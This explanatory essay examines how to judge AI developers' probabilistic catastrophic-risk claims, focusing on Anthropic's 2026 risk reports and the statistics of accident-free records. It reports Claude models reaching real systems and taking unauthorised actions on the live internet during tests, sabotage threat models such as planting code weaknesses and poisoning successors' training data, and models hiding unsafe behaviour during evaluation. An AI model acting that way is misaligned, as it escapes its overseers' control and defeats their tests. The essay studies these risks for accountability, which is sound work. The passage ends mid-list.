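# Holding AI developers accountable for probabilistic safety claims that cannot be falsified soon

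## What developers claim about catastrophic risk, and why the claims are hard to test

Companies that build the most capable AI systems make public statements about how likely those systems are to cause a catastrophe or help someone else cause one. Such a statement is a probabilistic safety claim, which sets an upper limit on the chance of a specified harm, in numbers or in words such as "very low". Governments, customers and investors have to decide what to do about a system now, but the harm may be years away or may never happen, which makes it difficult to hold a developer to its claim in the meantime.

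Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, has gone further than most developers in writing its claims down. Its *Risk Report* (2026), dated February, rated four risks. The first is sabotage, in which an AI model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions and so makes a later catastrophe more likely. The second is automated research fast enough to upset the balance of power between states, or to let AI systems with dangerous goals do unbounded harm. The third is known chemical and biological weapons held by individuals or small groups, and the fourth is new ones held by better-resourced teams. Anthropic published a second report on 14 August 2026.

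| Risk | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage (in August, "misalignment in high-stakes settings") | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research and development | Very low | Low, held with less confidence |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | February's rating corrected to low |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

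Accounts of the second row disagree. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document on ai.rud.is, says the rating for automated research "stays" at low. February's table has "very low", which is the claim the evaluation group METR examined in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The mistake is easy to make because Anthropic summed up all four risks as "low" just below the table. A news report carried by Webull gives the August rating as low and says confidence is weaker because the company's most concrete tests have saturated and no longer register gains in what the models can do. Two ratings therefore rose, although most headlines mentioned only misalignment, the tendency of a model to act against its developers' intentions.

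Anthropic's reason for raising the misalignment rating was unusual. Its formal argument had not changed and no catastrophe had happened, but the company trusted the argument less. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) quotes the company citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests and adding that its own arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the incidents. On 30 July the company reported three cases in which Claude models, running without their cyber safeguards for a test, reached real computer systems through a misconfigured test environment. Five days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's exercises.

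The blogger thezvi (2026) disputed the result in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He thought "very low" was misleading at best, leaned towards "medium", and pointed out that the labels have no strict definition. That leaves three candidate labels for the same evidence, and unless someone defines them, no fact about the world could determine which is right.

### Safety cases and risk reports

Developers make these claims in two kinds of document. The older is the safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer writes it before a major decision, such as whether to release a model. A reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and then it goes to the decision-maker, such as a board of directors or a regulator. In some industries the regulator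 both reviews and decides. The system counts as unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

A safety case needs an objective, an argument that the system meets it, supporting evidence, and a scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for a current AI model. Their objective is a chance below one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. They use an "inability argument", which holds that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because it lacks certain dangerous capabilities. The evidence would be material such as test results and reports from outside specialists who tried to make the model misbehave. The scope allows for one year of expected improvement in how people prompt the model and equip it with tools. If improvement exceeds that margin, the developer has to write a new case.

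Energy, petrochemical and transport companies adopted safety cases after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited the earlier practice of checking a design against a rulebook. Practitioners mostly think safety cases work, but critics reply that an adequate one is very hard to write or review, and that a poor one gives false assurance. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence either way, and that the nature of the risk makes such evidence hard to produce. Showing that a method prevents rare disasters is hard for the same reason as showing that a system will not cause one.

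A risk report is a developer's periodic published assessment of the catastrophic risk its models pose with their safeguards in place. Anthropic's risk reports cover all the company's activities, including models that only its staff use, whereas a safety case argues that one system is safe in one setting. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary framework behind the reports, calls for one every three to six months, accurate as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Each must set out the threats considered, the evidence on what the models can do and tend to do, the safeguards in place, the remaining risk, and why the company thinks the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic also distinguishes absolute risk, which the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices, from marginal risk, which its own systems add to the risk other developers'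 systems already pose. A developer can therefore truthfully report a small marginal risk even when the absolute risk is large.

Under the policy, Anthropic gathers the evidence for its own claims and approves the conclusions. Its specialists draft the report, colleagues criticise it, and then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with oversight powers over the company, receive the report only after that approval, unless the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, in which case both must approve it too. At least 200 employees see the full text, and the public gets a redacted version. Outside review is required only in narrow circumstances or when the Trust asks for it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomes the reports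 and expresses hope that other companies will copy them, but notes that they still rest largely on self-reporting.

Most other leading developers publish narrower claims. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework, a company-wide policy that sets capability thresholds and names the extra safeguards a model needs above them. When they report on major new models, they typically claim that a model has or has not reached a threshold. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in the summer of 2026 because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. Meta made a claim about marginal risk when it judged that releasing its open coding model, CWM, was unlikely to add meaningfully to the cyber, chemical or biological risk that other open models already posed. None of these statements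 gives a probability of catastrophe, and neither do Anthropic's labels. Outside researchers gave the one-in-ten-million figure as an illustration.

### Why waiting for the outcome does not work

Putting a number on the claim would help, but the claim would still be hard to test. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe this year at 1%, a critic puts it at 10%, and an onlooker thinks each equally likely to be right. If no catastrophe happens, the onlooker's confidence in the developer should rise only from 50% to about 52%, because the developer gave that outcome a 99% chance and the critic gave it 90%. If a catastrophe does happen, confidence in the developer should fall from 50% to about 9%, because the critic gave it ten times the chance that the developer did. Even that would not refute the developer's estimate, since events with a 1% chance do happen. A year without a catastrophe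 is weaker evidence still, and with rare events it is nearly always the only kind available.

The harm could also take years to appear, and for some threats it would be a higher likelihood of catastrophe, which no one could observe. Anthropic's list of ways a model might commit sabotage includes planting hidden weaknesses in code to help a future misaligned model and poisoning the data used to train its successors. Either could happen today and do its damage years later through a different system. The company gives priority to versions of the threat that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least 50% in relative terms, for example from 2% to 3%. At either likelihood the catastrophe would most likely never happen, and if it did, that would not show whether sabotage had raised the likelihood.

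Meanwhile the model changes. An airliner type or a reactor design stays in service for decades, so evidence about it accumulates. Anthropic's assessments of sabotage and misalignment have had a new subject almost every time:

- In October 2025 Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk, drawing mainly on Claude Opus 4.
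- The February 2026 report centred on Claude Opus 4.6.
- By April the company had issued an update for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic rated "very low, but higher than for" earlier models.
- The August report covered Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a somewhat stronger system that the company has no plans to release.

That makes four assessments in under ten months. Anthropic and its customers will have moved on from Opus 4.6 by the time anyone learns more about it.

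Developers reply that experience with an old model still counts if the new one closely resembles it. Anthropic (2025) designed its pilot analysis to extend to later models with similar capabilities and risk profiles, and listed the conditions under which a new model would qualify. This reasoning is sound to the extent that the models are alike. It is weakest when a new model is much more capable than the last, which is also when people most want to know whether the old evidence still applies. Anthropic, as quoted by thezvi, said that the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which came within weeks of the February report, was a bigger jump than the later step to Model 2.

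The threshold for a risk can also change from one report to the next. Anthropic revised its scaling policy four times between the two reports. One revision, which Anthropic (2026) described as a way to track the threat better, changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons from AI that could "significantly help" the people who might build them to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledged in August that its models may give such people significant uplift, but held that the models do not meet the new threshold. Revising a poor definition is reasonable, but a reader who sees "low" for this threat in both reports cannot assume that Anthropic used the same threshold both times.

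Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe harms, and gives as examples existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". After such an event, there might be no working court to hear a claim, no company to answer it and no claimants to be paid. Even a much smaller disaster could cost more than any developer owns. A firm that considers only its own losses has little reason to fear a penalty that nobody could collect, so accountability needs to start before the event.

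### Wrong, careless and dishonest claims

People who say a developer should be held accountable for its safety claims may have any of three faults in mind, and each requires different proof.

A claim is wrong when the risk is higher than the speaker said. For a one-off event, "the risk" has to mean something like the estimate a well-informed assessor would reach with all the relevant facts. Such errors can be discovered without a disaster. For example, Anthropic now says its February rating for known weapons should have been "low", because it has since found that its biological-weapons filters had not been running on contractors' traffic for eleven months.

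A claim is careless if the speaker lacked adequate evidence for it when making it, even if it turns out to be true. METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" rating for automated research, though the rating could still have been true. A developer can also investigate thoroughly, report fairly and still be wrong. The February weapons rating was wrong, but whether it was also careless depends on whether competent assessors would have thought to check the contractor platforms, which Anthropic left out of its analysis.

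A claim is dishonest when the speaker believes one thing and states another. The proof is in private records, such as drafts, internal estimates and messages between staff. Companies are harder to judge because a company has no single belief. Anthropic asked one of its own models to review the August report against internal documents, and the published review describes the decision to raise the misalignment rating as "genuinely contested inside the company". Senior people were on both sides, and neither side was lying. The practical test of a company's honesty is therefore what the people who signed the report believed and whether they disclosed the disagreement. Readers did learn of this disagreement, and also that the published label was more cautious than the company's own argument required.

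Distinguishing between the three also matters for incentives. Anthropic itself found and published the error in its February rating. A regulator that punished every wrong estimate as if it were a lie would give developers a reason to stop looking for their mistakes, or at least to stop writing them down.

Parts of a claim that catastrophic risk is low can be checked long before the claim itself. As soon as it is published, readers can check whether it specifies the harm, the period and the probability that "low" refers to. A developer that understands its systems well enough to put the chance of catastrophe at 1% should also be able to forecast nearer events, such as its next model's score on a given test or the number of serious incidents in the next six months, and those forecasts can soon be compared with results. The claim's assumptions, for example that a filter runs on all traffic,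 can also be publicly shown to be false. ai.rud.is found the August incident write-ups more useful than the risk labels because they were "specific, falsifiable claims about a real system". Outsiders with enough access can check whether the evidence supports the conclusion. A developer, or an insurer on its behalf, can also stake money on the estimate and risk losing it if the estimate was too low.

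## How much a record without accidents can show

Every year without a catastrophe lengthens a developer's event-free record, the period it has operated without the harm in question. This evidence accumulates without any effort from the developer, and statisticians can calculate how low a probability of harm it supports.

If the probability of a catastrophe is p each year, independent of other years, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and they call 3/n a 95% upper bound because if p were any higher, n years without a catastrophe would occur less than 5% of the time.

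Drug regulators use the rule for side effects that nobody in a trial suffered. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a particular reaction, the upper bound on the risk is 1 in 500. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide for drug-safety staff, notes that the rule can make a reaction nobody has seen look more common than it is. The bound is the highest risk consistent with the record, and the actual risk may be far lower.

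To support a claim of "at most 1 in 10,000 a year" with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 30,000 system-years without an event. The safety-case objective that Buhl and colleagues sketched, one in ten million a year, would need about 30 million. The public has had ChatGPT for four years. The approximation behind these figures is poor for so short a record, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 53% a year after four years without an event.

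### Choosing between two estimates

Onlookers often have to choose between a developer's estimate of risk and a critic's. They can compare the two with a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the record if one estimate is right divided by its chance if the other is right. If the developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year and the critic puts it at 10%, a year without one favours the developer by only 1.1 to 1. The ratios for successive years multiply, so it takes about 31 such years to favour the developer by 20 to 1. One catastrophe favours the critic by 10 to 1, which cancels about 24 of those years.

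| Rival estimates of annual risk | Quiet years needed to favour the lower by 20 to 1 | Quiet years that one event cancels |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 1% | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| 10% and 1% | 31 | 24 |
| 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 | 3,300 | 2,600 |
| 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10 million | 3.3 million | 2.6 million |

A short record can therefore be strong evidence against an extreme pessimist's estimate. It barely helps to decide between two people who both think the risk is small, as in most disputes about a "very low" rating. Starting opinions also matter, since someone who began by thinking the critic 100 times more likely to be right would still favour the critic by 5 to 1 after the 31 years.

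### Ultra-reliable software and self-driving cars

Aircraft engineers met this problem decades ago, when regulators wanted some flight equipment to have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours on average before it failed, so engineers testing one copy should expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait to 114 years, and one failure would still be too little data for a confident estimate.

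The two NASA researchers also examined a shortcut, extrapolating from how reliability improves as programmers fix bugs. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on less than 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend held, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in a paper also published in 1993. They judged that testing, growth models, redundancy and good engineering practice, even combined, would often fall several orders of magnitude short of what some applications demanded. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they revisited that paper and found its message still valid. Cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but confidence in the results still depended on whether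 the simulation was realistic and whether the program checking the answers was correct. They also corrected a common misreading that they had set a fixed limit of about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 on what anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and on what evidence engineers can collect about it.

How far a self-driving fleet must drive to demonstrate its safety depends on the target. People driving in the United States have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three a self-driving fleet would need about 300 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, gives the example of a much stricter requirement, one death per ten billion miles, which would take 30 billion miles without a death to demonstrate. A large fleet can reach 300 million miles because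 cars drive a great deal, and fatal crashes are frequent enough to count, but nobody can accumulate a comparable record for a catastrophe that has never happened.

### Whether pooling helps

Adding up the records of many systems is one way to reach 30,000 system-years faster, but five companies that each operate for four years supply only 20 company-years, which lowers the upper bound to about 14% a year. Even this modest gain depends on two assumptions that are in tension. The companies must be similar enough for one company's record to be evidence about another, yet their failures must be independent, so that each company-year is a separate trial.

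Conversations are far more plentiful. Suppose a model holds a billion a day and has gone three days without causing a certain harm. The rule of three gives an upper bound of one harmful conversation in a billion, which is still one a day at that volume. The daily volume cancels out, so after n days without the harm, the upper bound is 3/n events per day. Heavy traffic therefore does not strengthen a claim about how many events will occur next year at the same volume.

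Failures with a shared cause weaken the evidence further. Engineers once hoped to get ultra-reliable software by having separate teams write several versions of a program, which would then vote on each answer. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, the vote goes wrong on about three inputs in a trillion. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently. A long period without shared failures doesn't prove independence either. If shared failures happen once in ten million hours, a century of testing will probably reveal none. Yet that rate is a thousand times higher than it would be for independent versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours.

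Leading AI developers use similar training methods and much of the same public text. All copies of a model have the same weights, and they can also share a broken safeguard. Anthropic's missing filters on contractor traffic affected 133 million conversations, but those conversations were closer to one test of whether the company would notice such an error than to 133 million tests.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that if a sceptical assessor allows for the possibility that tests are not independent, their confidence in the system first rises as failure-free tests accumulate, then falls towards zero. It falls because a very long run without failures is also what one would expect if the tests were all alike, and such tests would reveal little about anything else.

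Attackers add a further difficulty because they choose their inputs. An attacker who finds a weakness will use it repeatedly and may publish it, so the rate of harm over the previous billion conversations is weak evidence of the rate over the next thousand. The model might also adapt. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) warns that an advanced model may hide unsafe behaviour during an evaluation, so a pass could itself be a sign of deception. The paper uses aviation's one-in-a-billion standard only as an analogy, because AI alignment has no base rates, no settled list of ways to fail and no stable conditions for measurement.

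Test scores have the same weakness when people read them as probabilities. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or only on pass rates. They propose at least weighting each failure rate by how often people make that kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. After weighting, that comes to about 1 unsafe answer per 100,000 real queries for self-harm and 7 for hateful or toxic requests. These rates are more useful than pass rates, but they still describe only ordinary users.

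### Starting from prior confidence

Engineers don't rely on the record alone. They also know how a system works and who checked it, which may give them good reason to think it safe before it runs. Zhao, Salako and colleagues, who study self-driving cars, note that such evidence may support stronger claims than testing can, but that combining the two in a principled way is an open problem. Conservative Bayesian inference is one attempt to do so. An assessor states a few beliefs they are willing to defend, and the calculation then uses the worst case those beliefs allow.

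*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts with the simplest case. An expert is 99% confident that a system will fail on fewer than 1 in 100,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion when the system has to act. The expert has no opinion about the remaining 1%, so the method assumes that in that case the system always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand could then be as high as x + y − xy, where x is the doubt (0.01) and y is the claimed limit (0.00001), which comes to almost exactly 1 in 100. Treating a limit of 1 in 1,000 as certain would require the doubt to be below 1 in 1,000, so 99% confidence in 1 in 100,000 does not justify it, although experts had hoped it would.

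This problem arose when Britain licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 demands for the protection software. The regulators accepted 1 in 1,000 after a review found that the rest of the plant's safety case could tolerate it. Later tests supported the weaker limit with high confidence. A run of 4,602 demands without a failure is enough to support 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence, if the tests resemble real use and the testers detect every failure.

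A record without accidents lowers the worst-case risk quickly at first, because a system that always fails would fail on its first mission, but the gains then slow down. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) consider an assessor who is 80% confident that the risk is no more than 1 accident in 100,000 missions. After 1,000 missions without an accident, the assessor can justify claiming a risk of about 1 in 10,000 on the next mission, which is still ten times the original limit.

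A record without failures supports a much stronger prediction if the assessor can argue that the system probably has no critical faults. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) start with 95% confidence that there are none, and conclude that n hours without a failure make another 10n hours without one likely. This is because a faulty system with a high failure rate would probably have failed already, and one with a very low failure rate will probably not fail soon. Even at the failure rate that makes the prediction weakest, the chance of getting through the further 10n hours is about 96%. If the assessor starts with 50% confidence, that worst-case chance is only about 60%.

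Rushby suggests in *Indefeasible Assurance* that aircraft certification works this way in practice. The prior confidence has to exceed about 90%, and the past record has to be at least a tenth as long as the period ahead. Supporting 100 million flight hours would take 10 million hours of experience, which no new aircraft has. But an airline begins with a few planes, and flight tests can support their first six months. Those six months then support the next six with a larger fleet, and the authorities can ground the aircraft if something goes wrong.

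An AI developer could release a model to a few users first and expand in the same way. Justifying the 90% would be harder, because a language model has no specification against which anyone could prove it correct, and outsiders regularly find inputs that make models misbehave. The most promising justification is the inability argument, but it becomes harder to make as models improve. Developers also replace models often, which cuts each record short.

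After a failure and repair, it is more cautious to keep both the failure and the earlier successes in the record, and to assume that the repair changed nothing, than to discard the record and start counting again. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites this result from Littlewood and Wright. A developer that patches each successful attack and then reports zero known attacks is using the less cautious method.

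### The chance that the argument is flawed

Prior confidence usually comes from an argument, and arguments can be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observed that when experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they are really giving its probability on the assumption that their calculation is sound. The theory may be mistaken, the model may omit something important, or someone may have slipped in the arithmetic. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

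P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

Suppose a developer calculates a risk of 1 in a million, but there is a 1% chance that its argument is flawed. If the argument is flawed, the risk is 1 in 1,000. The total risk is then about 11 in a million, with 10 of that coming from the possibility of a flaw. Refining the calculation to give a risk of 1 in a billion would lower the total only to about 10 in a million. Halving the chance of a flaw instead would lower it to about 6 in a million.

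Ord and his co-authors tested the idea on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. The chance that physicists have misunderstood something relevant is far greater. The collider may well be safe, but we can't tell from such a figure how far to trust the reasoning behind it.

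The 1% and the 1 in 1,000 are open to question, since a critic could make any technology look reckless by choosing larger numbers. A flawed argument can also have a true conclusion, and Bishop and colleagues accept that when safety claims turn out wrong, they usually seem not to be dangerously wrong. They want companies and regulators to count how often past claims, such as those about the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima, failed and how badly. No one has a long record of this kind for AI, but Anthropic's corrected weapons rating is a first entry. The company's higher misalignment rating in August reflected a rise in the formula's P(not A).

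Developers can also add a fall-back argument that limits the harm if their main safety argument fails. In Strigini's example, 90% of newly certified airliner types meet a limit of 1 accident in 10 million flights, while 10% are much worse, at 1 in 100. A passenger who knows nothing else about a new type faces a risk of up to about 1 in 1,000 per flight. If engineers could separately guarantee that even a bad type has at most 1 accident in 10,000 flights, that risk would drop to about 1 in 100,000. *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2025) finds that even modest fall-back arguments can improve the limits that anyone can justify early in a system's life. For an AI developer, the main argument might be that a model is not trying to cause harm, and the fall-back that monitoring would catch it if it were. The fall-back helps only if whatever makes the main argument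 fail doesn't also defeat the monitoring.

### Forecasting rare outputs from smaller samples

AI developers have one advantage over aircraft engineers because they can ask a model the same question thousands of times and measure how close it comes to a bad answer. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests two ways to estimate the chance of outputs too rare to appear in a random sample. The first searches for inputs that produce the rare output, then corrects the estimate for having searched. The second fits a probability distribution to the model's internal scores for each possible output and extends it beyond the observed examples. Both methods beat simple sampling on small models, and searching worked better.

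Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied extrapolation to large commercial models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Most of the team worked at Anthropic. For each test query, they measured an "elicitation probability", the chance p that the query produces the unwanted behaviour. They converted p to a score, −log(−log p), and took the ten highest-scoring queries. In many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises at the extreme end. They fitted that line to the ten queries and extended it to estimate how high the worst query in a much larger set would score.

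They tested this on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance, and this happened in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Some misses were large, and the average error across all settings was a factor of about 50. Most of these tests measured the chance of one specific sentence or keyword. In a smaller, more realistic trial, they sampled full answers and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. They also accurately forecast power-seeking and self-preserving choices, though only on artificial multiple-choice questions.

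The method assumes that future queries come from the same population as the test queries, so it does not cover attackers who learn from their failures. It also assumes that the straight line continues. Jones and colleagues checked this over at most three orders of magnitude, but extrapolating from a test of 1,000 queries to a day's traffic of a billion would span six. The method also forecasts only the model's outputs, and whether someone could turn a dangerous answer into a mass-casualty attack is uncertain for other reasons.

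Even so, these forecasts can be proved wrong soon enough to be useful. The researchers suggest running the calculation on live traffic, where the highest elicitation probability so far would show how close a model is to an unwanted behaviour and how much longer it can run at low risk. A developer that published such a forecast for the next month could compare it with the result at the end of the month.

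## What a risk estimate must state before anyone can check it

A monthly forecast of a model's worst answer can be checked because it specifies a behaviour, a period and a number. Anthropic's February 2026 rating of sabotage risk, "very low but not negligible", has no number and no end date. For such a claim to be checked, the developer must specify six things in advance: the event, the threshold of harm, the period, the models and uses covered, the safeguards assumed, and the uncertainty around the figure.

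### The parts of a checkable claim

A risk estimate must state the event it covers and the threshold for harm, because these determine what would count as a failure. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and avoids statutory definitions. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on transparency at AI developers, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The same model could pose a very low risk by Anthropic's definition and a much higher one by California's. Anthropic is more exact about new chemical and biological weapons, by which it means weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

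Some officials specify events much more precisely. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a scenario that the US terrorism insurance programme sent to insurers. In it, a car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, spreading 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium in a light south-westerly wind. Insurers had to estimate their losses, and their answers were comparable because they were all assessing the same event. But that scenario covers only a tiny part of the risk of terrorism. A developer needs to define a category of events broad enough to matter and clear enough that people would agree on what belongs in it.

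For AI, the claim must state two periods, one for when the model acts and one for when the harm appears, since sabotage may do its damage years later. It must also state whether the risk is per year, per decade or per model. A risk of 1 in 10,000 a year is about 1 in 1,000 over a decade, and a company that releases four models a year, each with a risk of 1 in 10,000, creates a risk of about 4 in 10,000 a year.

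Safety engineers already tie their claims to "a given application in a given operating environment", a phrase from a definition quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Anthropic defined the scope of its February sabotage claim about Claude Opus 4.6 fairly well. The claim covered harm caused largely by the model's own actions and excluded cases in which people's deliberate misuse played a central role, so the rating was not an estimate of the model's total risk.

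A risk estimate must state which safeguards it assumes, because the risk depends on whether they are running. If the risk is 1 in a million with a filter and 1 in 10,000 without it, leaving 1% of traffic unfiltered doubles the overall risk to about 2 in a million.

The developer should also give a range. Suppose its analysts think the risk is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. The overall chance is then about 1 in 2,000, the figure a decision-maker needs. A reviewer also needs the two original figures, because they show how far the estimate should move when new evidence arrives.

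The table rewrites the February claim along these lines. The numbers in the right-hand column are invented.

| Part of the claim | February 2026 | A checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe | Unauthorised tampering by the model that a named outside panel judges to have been a substantial cause |
| Threshold of harm | "Catastrophic" | At least 1,000 deaths or $100 billion in damage |
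| Period | No end date in the rating | Actions from March to August 2026, harm by the end of 2031 |
| Models and uses | Claude Opus 4.6, harm caused largely by the model | All use of Opus 4.6 by staff and customers |
| Safeguards | Those described in the report | Listed safeguards running on at least 99% of internal use; the claim lapses below that |
| Probability | "Very low but not negligible" | 1 in 10,000, with a range from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 |

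The second version would still be hard to refute before 2031, but readers could compare it with a critic's figure and find out within months whether the safeguards had run as stated.

### How people read "very low"

In 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior figure in the office that produced the estimate, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. He then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

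Publishing definitions of probability words does not ensure that readers interpret them as intended. The UN's climate panel defines "very likely" as at least 90% and "very unlikely" as at most 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave people sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probabilities the sentences were meant to convey. The answers were closer to 50% than the definitions allowed, even when people could look the definitions up. Answers fit the definitions better when the numerical range appeared beside the word.

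Words for small risks are particularly easy to misread. European drug regulators use "rare" for side effects that affect between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 patients. Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004) told some patients in words, and others in figures, how often a medicine caused a rare side effect. Both groups overestimated their own chance of having it, with an average estimate of about 18% among those who read the word and about 2% among those who read the figure.

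Everyday scales are also too coarse for catastrophic risks. The climate panel's lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything up to 1%. An annual risk of 1% and one of 1 in 10 million would both fall in it, although the first is 100,000 times the second.

Anthropic's risk scale leaves little room to show change. The April 2026 rating for Mythos Preview stayed within "very low" even though Anthropic thought the risk had risen. In June Anthropic corrected a system card, the document it publishes with a new model, because the summary gave the alignment risk as "low" when the company meant "very low". Two months later it raised the rating to "low". Readers had no figure either time to show how far apart the two ratings were.

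### Marginal and absolute risk

A developer also has to state what it compares its risk with. Suppose two companies offer models that would help an attacker equally well. The chance of a catastrophic attack this year is 4% if at least one model is available and 1% if neither is. Each company can truthfully claim a marginal risk of zero, because an attacker it turned away would use the other model. Together, though, they add three percentage points. If a regulator allowed each company to add at most one point, both would pass on marginal risk but fail on absolute risk, which is the risk when every developer behaves as they do.

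Anthropic used to promise to reduce the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in the third version of its scaling policy, arguing that if a careful developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the careless ones would set the pace of development and the world might be less safe. It added that this situation had not yet arisen. Any one company can reasonably make this argument, but if they all do, none of them has to reduce the shared risk.

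The policy has some protection against this. Anthropic promises to acknowledge significant absolute risk even where its own contribution is small. If it relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead when the industry-wide risk is high, it must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'. It will often know little about theirs, since competitors keep their strongest models and internal safeguards private.

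Marginal risk makes most sense where an attacker could switch to another developer's model. It is much less relevant to sabotage inside Anthropic, because if Claude did not tamper with Anthropic's systems, no competitor's model would be there to do so.

The date of the comparison also matters, because the risk a model adds to the risk already posed by competitors' models falls as those models improve, even if the model has not changed. Anthropic avoids this problem in its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons by comparing its models with a world that has only the best AI of 2023.

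### Building an estimate from a scenario

Developers mostly measure what a model can do, such as whether it passes a test on laboratory methods. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a score is an input to a risk estimate. The score isn't measured in units of harm, and it doesn't show who would use the capability or against whom. The paper calls for developers to set out each causal step from a model's capability to the harm, then estimate the likelihood and severity of that harm.

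*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this in six steps. The team, mostly from the research organisation SaferAI, developed the method using cyberattacks as their example.

1. Choose scenarios that represent the wider risk, by combining types of attacker, target and method.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of completing every stage of an attack, and the damage from each success.
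3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who use little or no AI.
4. Choose indicators of how much AI helps, such as a model's score on a hacking test.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change at a given score.
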